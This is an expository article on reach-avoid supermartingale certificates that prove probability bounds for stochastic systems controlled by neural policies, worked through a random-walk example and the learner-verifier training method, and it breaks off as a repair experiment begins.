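# Supermartingale certificates for the reach-avoid probability of neural policies

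## The problem: bounding the chance that a neural policy reaches its target safely

A supermartingale certificate is a function of a system's state. Its existence proves a claim about how the system behaves under random disturbances, for instance that with probability at least 99% a robot reaches its goal without a collision. Researchers in control theory and formal verification use such certificates for systems controlled by neural networks. The network is the policy, the function that chooses an action from the current state, and it is usually trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error on a reward. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, point out that most reinforcement learning algorithms optimise expected performance without considering safety constraints. A policy trained this way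 can earn a high average reward and still occasionally crash.

A reach-avoid specification requires a system to reach a target set of states without first entering an unsafe set. For example, a self-driving car may have to arrive at its destination without leaving its lane. According to *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, also often reduce to reach-avoid properties over an enlarged state space.

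### An inverted pendulum

A standard test problem is a rod that a motor has to balance upright while random kicks disturb it. The state consists of two numbers, the angle a from the upright position and the angular velocity v, both between −0.7 and 0.7. The policy picks a motor action u between −1 and 1. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, give the full equations. With their values for mass, length, gravity, damping and time step filled in, one step of the system is

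v′ = 0.9·v + 0.75·sin(a) + 8·u + 0.02·w₂

a′ = a + 0.05·v′ + 0.01·w₁

where v′ also has to stay between −5 and 5. The factor 0.9 is damping, the sine term is gravity pulling the rod further from upright, and 8·u is the motor. The two noise terms w₁ and w₂ are independent random numbers between −1 and 1, with small values likelier than large ones (the probability density is 1 − |w|, a triangle).

Suppose the rod leans at 0.3 and moves outward at 0.3. With the motor off and no noise, its velocity after one step is about 0.49, so it is falling faster. An action of about −0.06 would have stopped it, so the motor is easily strong enough. It remains uncertain whether the network picks suitable actions everywhere and how the kicks affect the rod in the meantime.

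The rod's angle and velocity both start between −0.3 and 0.3. The target set contains the states where both are between −0.2 and 0.2. A state is unsafe if the rod leans at least 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) to either side and is not moving back towards upright.

### The system and its reach-avoid probability

The pendulum is an instance of a discrete-time stochastic system, in which a function f gives the next state from the current state, the action and the noise. Without a policy such a system is a Markov decision process: somebody still has to choose the actions, and until then no run has a probability. Putting a policy π in that place gives

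x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)).

The policy is deterministic and has no memory, and each step draws independent noise from the same distribution. The probabilities for the next state therefore depend only on the current state, which makes the system a Markov process. Given a starting state, these probabilities determine the probability of every event in an infinite run. The Markov property also makes it possible to answer a question about whole runs by checking a condition on single steps at each state.

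The reach-avoid probability from an initial state x₀ is the probability that the system is in the target set at some time t and has not been in the unsafe set at any time up to t. A policy satisfies the specification with threshold p if this probability is at least p from every initial state. There is no deadline, so a rod that wobbles for an hour before it settles still succeeds. A rod that wobbles forever without falling or settling fails. Events after the first visit to the target don't count, so a rod that reaches the small square and topples later still succeeds. A run that starts in the target succeeds at time zero.

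Both groups assume that the state space is bounded and that f and π are Lipschitz continuous. A function has Lipschitz constant L if any two inputs at distance d give outputs at most L·d apart. In the pendulum, shifting the angle by d changes the next velocity by at most 0.75·d and the next angle by at most 1.0375·d. The sum of these factors, 1.7875, is the constant that Badings and colleagues use for the state. The constant for the action is 8.4, so the pendulum can react far more strongly to a change in the network's output than to an equal change in its own position. A computer can examine only finitely many states, and the Lipschitz constants let it extend what it finds at one state to nearby states.

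### What simulation leaves open

We can estimate the reach-avoid probability by running the model many times and counting the successes. If 10,000 runs from one initial state all succeed, we can say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure from that state is below about 0.03%. A bound obtained this way may be wrong one time in twenty. Higher thresholds need more runs. Supporting a success probability of 99.9999%, a figure that Badings and colleagues reach by proof, takes about three million runs without a failure.

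No number of runs can cover all the initial states, because there are infinitely many. Sampling them at random estimates an average over the square, which can hide a small corner from which the policy usually fails. Each simulation must also stop at some point, when some runs may still be undecided. Counting those runs as failures avoids overstating the policy's success, but it lowers the estimate.

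Žikelić and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that give a controller statistical safety guarantees one step at a time. At each state, such a method has a high probability of finding an action that is itself safe with high probability, so the error accumulates from state to state. If each step is safe with probability 99.9% and failures are independent, the chance of completing a thousand steps safely is about 37%.

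Certificate methods aim to prove that, from every initial state and over an unlimited horizon, the reach-avoid probability is at least p. This bound has no sampling error, but proving it requires f and the full noise distribution, and the proof holds for those equations, not for any physical rod. Simulation needs only a model that runs. With enough runs, its estimate is also close to the true value, whereas a proved lower bound can be correct and still be far below it.

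### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

For any function V that assigns a number to each state, the value of V one step after state x is random because the next state depends on the noise w. Its average over the noise is the expected value, written E[V(f(x, π(x), w))]. The certificate methods compare this average with the current value, V(x).

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and moves 0.01 forward or slips 0.01 back at each step. On flat ground it slips one time in four. Let V be the robot's distance from the target. The expected change in V in one step is ¾·(−0.01) + ¼·(0.01) = −0.005 at every position. Although some steps increase V, its average falls by a fixed amount per step, which cannot continue forever because V is nonnegative. So with probability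 1 the robot gets within distance 1, where it stops, after 1,800 steps on average.

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its present value. The robot's distance is a supermartingale, and so is a gambler's wealth in a casino where every bet is fair or favours the house, whatever the gambler's betting strategy.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a nonnegative supermartingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches L is at most 1/L. This result is called Ville's inequality. If the gambler starts with one euro and never goes into debt, the chance of ever holding 20 euros is at most 5%, regardless of the strategy or how long the gambler plays.

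The proof considers a large crowd of such gamblers, each of whom goes home on reaching L euros. No bet raises the expected wealth, so after any number of rounds the average over the crowd, including those at home, is at most one euro. Everybody at home holds at least L euros and nobody holds less than zero, so the fraction at home is at most 1/L. This bound holds after any number of rounds, so it also holds for a game without end.

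The bound cannot be improved in general. A gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets everything on each toss of a fair coin reaches 16 euros by winning four times in a row, which has probability exactly 1/16. The bound also requires that the gambler never go into debt. With unlimited credit, a gambler who bets one euro at a time on a fair coin eventually reaches any sum with probability 1.

For a controlled system, the value of V along a run plays the role of wealth. Suppose that V is nonnegative, at most 1 on every initial state of the pendulum and at least 20 on every unsafe state, and that its expected value never rises. To enter the unsafe set, the pendulum would have to reach a state where V is at least 20 after starting where V is at most 1, so the probability that it ever does so is at most 5%. The inequality bounds the maximum of V over the entire run, as safety requires, because a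 rod that enters the unsafe set and swings back has still failed.

So far this shows only that the rod probably stays out of the unsafe set. It could still hover forever between the target and the unsafe set. Proving that it also reaches the target requires V to fall on average by a fixed amount whenever the rod is outside the target, as the robot's distance does. Žikelić and colleagues combine the two requirements in one function, the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), and replace 20 with 1/(1−p).

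### Where the method comes from

Proofs about how a system moves have long relied on a quantity that only decreases. In control theory this quantity is a Lyapunov function, which Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, likens to stored energy. It has its minimum at a resting point and falls along every path nearby, so the system must settle there. Computer scientists have argued in the same way about programs since Robert Floyd's work of 1967. A ranking function shrinks with every pass through a loop and has a lowest value, so the loop must end. In a system with noise, the quantity may not fall every time, so Harold Kushner's stochastic stability theory of 1965 requires it to fall only on average. Barrier certificates are the counterpart of Lyapunov functions for safety, and separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Stephen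 Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie extended them to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching in 2004, and published a version for stochastic systems with George Pappas three years later. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013), in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, applied supermartingales to loops that make random choices, and showed that a program terminates with probability 1 if it has a ranking supermartingale. Their definition, as described in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017), requires the average to fall by at least a constant ε > 0 at every state short of termination. Without such a constant, the falls could become smaller and smaller and the program might never finish. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) then sought a lower bound on the probability of termination instead of a yes-or-no answer. Most certificates in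 this literature were polynomials of low degree or similarly restricted formulas. Certificates that use neural networks are recent, and include the RASM of 2022.

### Two ways to a proved bound

*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) sorts the existing methods for continuous systems into two classes, and each class has its defenders.

Certificate methods keep the system continuous and search for a single function of its states that meets the conditions. Such a function proves the bound for every initial state and over unlimited time. Žikelić and colleagues object that in finite models, approximation errors accumulate at each step and restrict the method to a fixed time horizon. The main work in certificate methods is finding the function, and a failed search does not show that the policy violates the bound.

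One approach uses finite models, or abstractions, which divide the state space into cells. Noise can carry the system from one cell into several, so the model gives the probability of moving from each cell to every other, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains. An interval Markov decision process (interval MDP) instead gives a lower and an upper bound on each probability. A model checker, a program that analyses finite models exhaustively, then computes the answer. Abate, who has worked on both this approach and certificates, credits abstractions with sound, automatic results that a finer partition can sharpen. The drawback is the number of cells, since a grid with 100 divisions per variable has 10,000 cells for the pendulum and 100 million for a drone with four state variables.

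## How a reach-avoid supermartingale proves a probability bound

A random walk on the positions 0 to 4 can illustrate the whole argument with numbers. The walk starts at 1, and each step moves it down by one with probability 0.75 or up by one with probability 0.25. Position 0 is the target, position 4 is unsafe, and the walk stays there once it reaches either. This is a very crude model of a pendulum, where 0 is upright, 4 is fallen over, and the policy pushes the right way three times out of four.

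We can solve this walk exactly and use the solution to judge how good a certificate for it is. Let F(x) be the probability of hitting 4 before 0 from position x. Then F(0) = 0, F(4) = 1, and for the positions between them F(x) = 0.75·F(x−1) + 0.25·F(x+1). Rearranging gives F(x+1) − F(x) = 3·(F(x) − F(x−1)), so each gap is three times the one below it. The four gaps are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9 : 27 and sum to 1, so the lowest gap, F(1) − F(0), is 1/40. Starting from 1, the walk therefore fails with probability 2.5%, and its reach-avoid probability is 97.5%.

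### The four conditions

For a threshold p, call the number 1/(1−p) the level. It is 4 for a threshold of 75% and 100 for a threshold of 99%. A continuous function V on the states is a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), as Žikelić and colleagues define it, if it meets four conditions:

1. **Nonnegativity:** V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. **Initial condition:** V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
3. **Safety condition:** V(x) ≥ 1/(1−p) at every unsafe state.
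4. **Expected decrease condition:** there is a single number ε > 0 such that E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target where V(x) < 1/(1−p).

If such a function exists, the reach-avoid probability is at least p from every initial state.

The simplest candidate for the walk is V(x) = x. It is 1 at the start and 4 at the unsafe position, so the safety condition holds with a level of 4, which corresponds to p = 75%. From positions 1, 2 and 3, the expected change in V is 0.75·(−1) + 0.25·(+1) = −0.5, so the decrease condition holds with ε = 0.5. This proves that the walk succeeds with probability at least 75%, which is a rather weak bound.

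The original 2022 definition differs only in that it also requires the decrease at states where V equals the level exactly. The proof in the same paper never uses this requirement, and Badings and colleagues drop it, as the list above does. In the walk example, V cannot fall at position 4 because the walk stays there, so under the 2022 definition V(x) = x proves every threshold below 75% but not 75% itself.

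### From single steps to whole runs

The conditions constrain only single steps, but the theorem covers runs of unlimited length. The proof connects the two by tracking the value of V along a run up to a suitably chosen stopping time.

The proof uses a sequence that equals V at each step until the run enters the target or reaches a state where V is at or above the level. From then on, the sequence stays at 0 if the run entered the target with V below the level, and at the level otherwise. The sequence has to be frozen because the four conditions don't limit V afterwards. V may rise after a visit to the target, but by then the run has already succeeded. V may also rise from states where it is at or above the level. The proof counts any run that reaches such a state before succeeding as a failure, even if the state is safe and the run would have recovered.

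This record is a nonnegative supermartingale. While the run is going, V falls by at least ε on average in the next step. The recorded value is never larger than V at the new state, because freezing replaces V either with 0, when V is at least 0, or with the level, when V is at least the level. So the record also falls by at least ε on average until it is frozen, after which it doesn't change.

The proof next shows that a run stops with probability 1. Žikelić and colleagues start from Joseph Doob's theorem that a nonnegative supermartingale converges to some value with probability 1. This isn't enough by itself, since the record could converge to a value between 0 and the level while the pendulum hovers forever. The constant ε rules this out, and Badings and colleagues give a short argument that doesn't use Doob's theorem. Each step before the run stops lowers the record's expected value by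 at least ε. If a run takes N steps on average before it stops, the average record has dropped by at least ε·N from its initial value V(x₀). It cannot drop below zero, so N is at most V(x₀)/ε. A positive chance of never stopping would make N infinite. For the walk with V(x) = x, the bound is 1/0.5 = 2 steps, and the true average is 1.8.

The last step uses Ville's inequality. The record starts at 1 or less, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/(1−p) is at most 1−p. Every other run stops in the target, and V stays below 1/(1−p) until then. Since V is at least 1/(1−p) on every unsafe state, such a run cannot have visited one. So with probability at least p, the system reaches the target and avoids the unsafe set until then.

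The same reasoning shows that the success probability from any other state x is at least 1 − (1−p)·V(x). A single certificate therefore gives a lower bound for every state, though the bound can be far below the true probability in some of them. With V(x) = x, the bound is 50% from position 2 and 25% from position 3, where the true probabilities are 90% and 67.5%.

### What each condition is for

The avoidance bound follows from the initial condition, the safety condition and V not rising on average, so ε = 0 would be enough for it. The proof that runs reach the target uses ε > 0, which forces each run to stop either in the target set or at the level. The avoidance bound then limits how many runs can stop at the level. Both arguments also need V to be nonnegative.

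Without the requirement that ε > 0, a certificate can give a false bound. If the walk is changed so that it stays at position 2 forever once it gets there, it reaches the target only if its first step goes down, which has probability 75%. The function with values 0, 1, 4, 13 and 40 at the five positions never rises on average. Its expected next value is 0.75·0 + 0.25·4 = 1 at position 1, 4 at position 2, and 0.75·4 + 0.25·40 = 13 at position 3. With a level of 40, it would therefore prove a bound of 97.5% if ε = 0 were allowed. That bound is correct for avoiding position 4, which the changed walk never reaches, but wrong for reaching the target.

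For the original walk, the bound can be wrong if the function may take negative values. A function with values −3, 1, 12, 44 and 100 at positions 0 to 4 falls on average by at least 0.25 at positions 1, 2 and 3. It is 1 at the start and 100 at the unsafe position, which would prove a probability of at least 99%, but the true probability is 97.5%. The negative value at the target lowers the average next value at position 1, so the function can rise more steeply towards the unsafe position and still fall on average.

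### Better certificates for the same walk

V(x) = x gives a bound of only 75% because it grows too slowly towards the unsafe position. The exponential function V(x) = 2^(x−1) gives a better bound. It is 1 at the start and 8 at position 4, so p = 1 − 1/8 = 87.5%. Its expected next value is 0.75/2 + 0.25·2 = 0.875 times its present value, so it falls by an eighth on average at every step. The smallest expected fall is ε = 0.125, at position 1.

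With base b in place of 2, the factor is 0.75/b + 0.25·b, which is below 1 exactly when b lies between 1 and 3. The proved threshold is 1 − 1/b³, which approaches 1 − 1/27, or 96.3%, as b approaches 3. At b = 3 the factor is 1, so there is no decrease.

With V(x) = x, the walk starts with a value of 1. It takes 1.8 steps on average, and V falls by an expected 0.5 on each, or 0.9 in total. The remaining 0.1 is the expected final value, and it comes from the 2.5% of runs that end at position 4, where V is 4. Ville's inequality doesn't include the decrease of 0.9. Its bound of 25% covers the worst case, in which failed runs account for all of the initial value.

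With base 3, the expected value of the exponential function stays constant until the run ends. But the function is still 1/3 at the target, where 97.5% of runs end, and this also loosens the bound. Subtracting 1/3 everywhere and rescaling so that the start is at 1 again gives V(x) = (3^x − 1)/2, which takes the same values 0, 1, 4, 13 and 40 that produced the false proof for the stuck walk. V(x) is exactly 40 times the failure probability F(x), so a level of 40 gives the true probability of 97.5%.

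However, this function is not a RASM, because its expected change is zero at every position between the ends and the decrease condition needs a positive ε. No other choice of V can prove a threshold of 97.5% either. The walk takes at least one step before it stops, so under any RASM the average value at the stop is at most 1 − ε. The failed runs contribute at least 2.5% of the level to this average, so the level must be below 40 and the threshold below 97.5%. In general, the true probability from an initial state outside the target is strictly higher than any threshold a RASM proves.

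We can get as close to the 97.5% threshold as we like, though. Let T(x) be the expected number of steps until the walk stops, which is 0, 1.8, 3.2, 3.4 and 0 at the five positions. T counts every step, so it falls by exactly 1 per step on average. If we add 0.01·T(x) to (3^x − 1)/2, the sum falls by 0.01 per step on average. Its value at the start is 1.018, so we divide the whole function by 1.018. This lowers the value at position 4 from 40 to 39.29, and the threshold from 97.5% to 97.455%. A smaller multiple of T lowers the threshold by less.

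| Function V | Values at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | ε | Threshold proved | Bound on average steps, V(x₀)/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 75% | 2 |
| 2^(x−1) | 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 8 |
| 2.9^(x−1) | 0.34, 1, 2.9, 8.4, 24.4 | 0.016 | 95.9% | 61 |
| (3^x − 1)/2 | 0, 1, 4, 13, 40 | 0 | not a RASM | none |
| (3^x − 1)/2 + 0.01·T(x), divided by 1.018 | 0, 1, 3.96, 12.80, 39.29 | 0.0098 | 97.455% | 102 |

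The bound on time in the table's last column gets worse as the threshold improves, because a good time bound needs a function that falls quickly, and the functions that give good probability bounds barely fall. The walk takes 1.8 steps on average, but its best certificate for the probability only proves that the average is at most 102.

We don't know the failure probability of a pendulum controlled by a neural policy, so we can't write down a function with the right shape and have to find one by training.

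### Reaching only: ranking supermartingales

If there are no unsafe states, the safety condition holds trivially and the level is not needed. The certificate is then a ranking supermartingale, known from program analysis. This is a nonnegative function that falls by at least ε on average everywhere outside the target, so the system reaches the target with probability 1. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) adapted it to systems with neural policies and used it to prove stability, meaning that the system almost surely enters a region and stays there because no noise can push it out.

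One practical reason to prefer ranking supermartingales to Harold Kushner's stochastic Lyapunov functions is that they are easier to represent with a neural network. A stochastic Lyapunov function has to be exactly zero throughout the target and positive outside it, which is hard to achieve with a network. A ranking supermartingale only has to fall by ε in expectation at each step outside the target. The network's output can even be negative, because it has a minimum on a bounded state space, and adding a constant raises the whole function above zero without changing the differences between its values. Adding a constant to a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), however, changes the ratio between the initial value and the unsafe value, which determines the probability threshold.

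Ranking supermartingales also bound how long the system takes to reach its target. Suppose position 4 of the walk is harmless and the walk always steps back from it to 3. Then V(x) = x proves the walk reaches 0 with probability 1 and within 2 steps on average. The probability that it needs t steps or more is at most V(x₀)/(ε·t), which is 2% for 100 steps. For systems whose steps have bounded length, Lechner and colleagues derive a second bound that shrinks exponentially with t. For the walk, this bound is about 0.5% at 100 steps and 0.002% at 200.

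Because a ranking supermartingale implies a finite average time to reach the target, some systems that reach it with probability 1 have no such certificate. One example is a fair random walk on 0, 1, 2 and so on, which moves up or down with probability one half each. It reaches 0 with probability 1, but the average time it takes is infinite. For any probability threshold below 1, a RASM V only has to decrease in expectation until it reaches the level, and the average time the walk takes to hit either 0 or a fixed height is finite. RASMs can therefore prove bounds such as 99% or 99.99% for this walk.

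One could also learn a ranking supermartingale first, then rescale it to be at most 1 on the initial states and derive a safety bound from how high it is on the unsafe ones. V(x) = x in the five-state walk is an example. This bound can be weak because the function is trained only to decrease in expectation, not to be high on the unsafe states. Žikelić and colleagues tried this method as a baseline. On their version of the pendulum, it proved a bound of 47.9%, compared with 92.1% for a RASM. On a task where an agent has to steer around two obstacles, it failed, while the RASM method proved 90.4%.

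### Avoiding only: stochastic barrier functions

Without a target, the system only has to stay out of the unsafe set forever. The certificate for this is a stochastic barrier function, which meets the first three RASM conditions and does not rise on average wherever it is below the level. Ville's inequality then gives the bound p, as it gave 95% for the pendulum with a level of 20.

Žikelić and colleagues obtain this case from their definition by leaving the target empty and setting ε to 0. Here ε must be 0 because a continuous function on a closed, bounded state space has a minimum, and from the state where it is reached, the function's expected value at the next step cannot be lower. For the same reason, the minimum of a RASM always lies in the target, since V must fall in expectation at every other state below the level.

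The function (3^x − 1)/2, which failed as a RASM, is a valid barrier function for the walk and proves that the walk avoids position 4 with probability 97.5%, the exact value. This suggests proving reach-avoid bounds with two functions, one for avoidance and one for reaching. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this pair with the RASM and several other conditions. For the walk, using (3^x − 1)/2 for avoidance and V(x) = x for reaching proves exactly 97.5% and at most 2 steps, which no RASM can do.

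The barrier function in this pair must not rise on average inside the target either, so it proves that the system stays safe forever, even after reaching the target. This suits the walk, which stays at 0, and programs, which end, but not a system that can leave the target again. Cao and colleagues give the example of a system with a bounded safe region and Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit. A large enough disturbance eventually pushes the system out of the safe region. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore zero, and the pair proves nothing, even if nearly every run reaches the target first. In one of their numerical tests, the system had to stay inside a disc until it reached a smaller one. A search for a suitable pair failed even for a threshold of 15%, while another condition, which imposes no requirement inside the target, succeeded at 65%.

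Using a single function also has a computational drawback. In the pair, the regions where each function must fall or must not rise are fixed in advance. A mixture of two valid pairs is therefore also valid, and for systems described by polynomials, standard convex optimisation can search for one. The region where a RASM V must fall depends on V itself, because it ends where V reaches the level. Mixing two valid RASMs can therefore produce an invalid one, so the search loses this convex structure.

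### Why the threshold cannot be 1

The definition excludes a threshold of p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, because the level 1/(1−p) would require dividing by zero. Setting the level to infinity would not work either, because a continuous function on a closed, bounded state space is finite everywhere.

The exclusion affects even perfectly safe systems. Suppose the walk always steps down, so that from position 1 it reaches the target in one step and never goes near 4. The values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1,000,000 form a valid RASM and prove a bound of 99.9999%. Replacing the million with a billion proves a higher bound, but no finite number proves 100%. Proving 100% requires an additional non-probabilistic argument, such as showing that no possible noise lets the system leave a region that contains the initial states and no unsafe ones. A ranking supermartingale on that region then proves that the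 system reaches the target.

### Systems that leave the state space

The proof also assumes that the system never leaves the set of states on which V is defined. Otherwise the expected value of V after one step is undefined, because the system may land where V has no value. Cao and colleagues point out that for many systems, the only set the system never leaves is the whole unbounded space. They therefore treat states outside the set as unsafe and give V a value of at least 1/(1−p) there. The theorem then holds again, and a run that leaves the set before reaching the target counts as a failure.

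The RASM conditions are sound but not complete. Whatever a RASM certifies is true, but a policy can meet its specification even when no RASM exists to prove it. For the five-state walk, a RASM exists for every probability bound below 97.5%, because adding a small multiple of the stopping time T to F always produces one. This construction requires knowing F and T exactly, and both must be continuous when the states form a continuum.

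## Learning the certificate and the policy together

To find a RASM for a neural policy, Žikelić and colleagues train a second neural network as the certificate. Training alone doesn't prove that this network is a RASM, because it can meet the conditions at every training state and violate them at states in between. Their algorithm therefore alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a candidate V and usually adjusts the policy at the same time. The verifier either proves that V is a RASM or returns states where the proof fails, and the learner adds these to its training data.

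*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys this method, a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Other researchers had already used this kind of synthesis to learn Lyapunov functions for systems without noise.

### Pre-training the policy

Training two networks at once from random weights tends to be unstable, because each depends on the other and the parts of their joint loss differ in scale. The algorithm therefore trains the policy alone first. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that runs the current policy, estimates which actions did better than expected, and makes them somewhat more likely. The reward is +1 for each step in the target set, −1 for each step in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere.

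Žikelić and colleagues train the policy with PPO, usually for 100 iterations of 30 system runs each, or 3,000 runs in total. They add random noise to the actions to make the policy explore, and reduce the noise over the first 50 iterations. The resulting policy mostly does the right thing but has no guarantee.

### One loss term per condition

The certificate network has two hidden layers of 128 units and a single output. The output passes through the softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive, so V is nonnegative by construction. Each of the other three RASM conditions has its own term in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

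The learner keeps three sets of states, C_init, C_unsafe and C_decrease. At the start they contain the points of a grid that lie in the initial set, in the unsafe set and outside the target. The three terms are

L_init = the largest value of max(V(x) − 1, 0) over x in C_init

L_unsafe = the largest value of max(1/(1−p) − V(x), 0) over x in C_unsafe

L_decrease = the average of max(M(x) − V(x) + τ·K, 0) over x in C_decrease

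Here M(x) is the mean of V(f(x, π(x), w)) over N random draws of the noise w, which estimates the expected value of V after one step. The margin τ·K accounts for the states between grid points. Each loss term is zero where its condition holds and grows with the size of the violation.

In the five-state walk, for example, there are no states between positions, so we need no margin, and we can use exact averages for M. For a threshold of 75%, the level is 4. Suppose the current candidate V has the values 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 3 and 3.5 at positions 0 to 4. The walk starts at position 1, where V should be at most 1 but is 1.2, so L_init is 0.2. Position 4 is unsafe, and V should be at least 4 there but is 3.5, so L_unsafe is 0.5. At position 2, the expected next value is 0.75·1.2 + 0.25·3 = 1.65, which is 0.25 above the current value. V doesn't rise on average at positions 1 and 3, or at position 4,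 where the walk stays put, so these contribute zero. L_decrease is the average over the four positions outside the target, which is 0.25/4, or about 0.06.

Gradient descent changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce the total loss. Here it would lower V at positions 1 and 3 and raise it at 2 and 4. Changing the policy could also repair position 2. If the policy pushed the walk down there with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75, the expected next value would be 0.9·1.2 + 0.1·3 = 1.38, which is below the current value at position 2, so V would not need to change. The learner can make both kinds of change because L_decrease depends on the weights of both networks. L_init and L_unsafe depend only on V.

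Žikelić and colleagues also add an auxiliary term that pushes the minimum of V into the target set. Every valid RASM has its minimum there, so the term doesn't exclude any of them. In their runs, it sometimes kept the policy from drifting away from its task.

### Why the learner samples and the verifier may not

When V and π are neural networks, there is no known formula for the expected value of V after one step. The learner can use a sample mean, because it needs only a rough direction for improvement and errors in different batches tend to cancel. The verifier needs a guaranteed upper bound, since a single underestimate could make it accept a function that isn't a RASM, and Lechner and colleagues point out that sampling gives only statistical bounds. Their verifier instead divides the range of the noise into cells and computes the upper bound from the largest possible value of V in each.

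At position 2 of the walk, for example, the true expected next value is 1.65, while V is 1.4. With 16 sampled steps, the mean next value is below 1.4 whenever at least 15 steps go down, which happens about 6% of the time. The loss then shows no violation. Over thousands of training states, it is bound to miss some violations this way.

So a loss of zero doesn't prove that V is a valid RASM. A valid RASM can also have a positive loss, because some sample means are too high. Žikelić and colleagues prove that if V passes the verifier's checks and the Lipschitz constants are within their limits, the loss tends to zero with probability 1 as the number of samples grows.

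Another option is to put guaranteed bounds into the training loss. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, do this for continuous-time systems. They divide the state space into cells, compute the worst possible violation of each condition in every cell, and add these up. Once the sum is zero, V is a valid certificate and no separate verifier is needed. Their program regularly splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions comfortably. The drawback is that every training step has to compute bounds over the whole partition, whereas a sampled loss only needs evaluations at points.

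### Why large Lipschitz constants cost extra

The loss has one more part, a penalty on the Lipschitz constants of both networks. The factor K in the margin is

K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)

where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system and the policy. The steeper the functions, the more V can change between two grid points, and the more V has to fall at the grid points themselves. The margin is the mesh τ times K. If training halves K, the mesh can be twice as wide for the same margin. The verifier then needs only a quarter as many grid points in two dimensions and a sixteenth in four.

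K also depends on the policy's Lipschitz constant, L_π. In the pendulum, L_f is 8.4, so each unit added to L_π adds 8.4·L_V to K. Penalising L_π favours policies whose actions change little when the state changes slightly, and Žikelić and colleagues apply this penalty even during pre-training.

The penalty for a network is the amount by which an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant exceeds a tolerated value, and is zero below that value. The learner computes the bound by finding the largest column sum of absolute weights in each layer's weight matrix and multiplying these sums together. A factor λ weights the penalties relative to the other terms. Chatterjee and colleagues set the tolerated value of L_V to δ/(τ·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)), which keeps the margin τ·K at or below a chosen δ. Lechner and colleagues print the same penalty formula with the subtraction reversed, which would penalise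 small constants instead of large ones.

### From candidate to certificate

The verifier computes the Lipschitz constants of the trained networks and then checks the initial, safety and expected decrease conditions. If a grid point outside the target fails the decrease check and its value is below the level, it goes into C_decrease. If a cell fails the initial or safety check, its corners go into C_init or C_unsafe, provided they lie in the initial or unsafe set. The learner then retrains both networks on the larger sets, the verifier uses a finer grid, and the loop repeats. Some of the returned states violate a condition of the RASM itself, while others fail only because of the margin and would pass on a finer grid.

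A new round may not improve V, because the loss is not convex, so gradient descent may settle in a poor solution, and repairing V in one place can damage it elsewhere. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a candidate, or returns "unknown" if time runs out first. The learner's mistakes can waste time but can't produce a false guarantee, because the verifier's proof doesn't depend on how V was found.

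Rescaling V after the loop has finished can improve the bound. Žikelić and colleagues subtract the minimum of V everywhere and then divide by the largest value on the initial set. For the walk, this turns V(x) = 2^(x−1) into 2^x − 1, whose values are 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15. The proved probability rises from 87.5% to 1 − 1/15, or 93.3%, without any new training. Žikelić and colleagues compute the new level from the smallest value of V on the unsafe set. The expected decrease must hold for all values up to that level, so if the new level is higher than the old one, the verifier must check more states.

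### The first experiments

Žikelić and colleagues published their results in 2022 and presented them at the AAAI conference in 2023. They tested the algorithm on three tasks, each with two state variables. All policies and certificates had two hidden layers of 128 units, and they limited each run to three hours. They ran the algorithm with several thresholds and reported the highest one for which it found a certificate.

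The simplest task is a linear system with a limited action. It starts in one of two narrow strips that touch the target, and the unsafe states are far away at the edges of the state space. The second task is the pendulum described earlier. In the third, an agent starts at the left or right edge of a square and has to reach the middle while avoiding obstacles at the top and bottom. As the agent gets closer to an obstacle, its action has less effect and the dynamics pull it in more strongly.

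With policies pre-trained for 100 PPO iterations, the algorithm certified reach-avoid probabilities of 93.3% on the linear system, 92.1% on the pendulum and 90.4% on collision avoidance. The baseline of rescaled ranking supermartingales reached 83.4% on the linear system and 47.9% on the pendulum, and failed on collision avoidance. The difference is largest where the system can easily enter unsafe states on its way to the target. No outside method gave reach-avoid guarantees over unlimited time for such systems, so the experiments did not include one for comparison.

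These numbers are lower bounds. For the linear system, some policy succeeds with probability 100%, because an action of −0.2 takes the system from anywhere in the right-hand strip into the target in one step, whatever the noise, and +0.2 does the same from the left. If the trained policy's true success probability is close to 100%, most of the 6.7-percentage-point gap between the bound and 100% comes from a loose certificate rather than a bad policy. Later work has reached much higher thresholds.

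### Repairing an undertrained policy

In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues stopped the pre-training after only 20 PPO iterations, less than halfway through the exploration-noise schedule. They then ran the loop once with the learner changing only the certificate and once with it free to change the policy as well.

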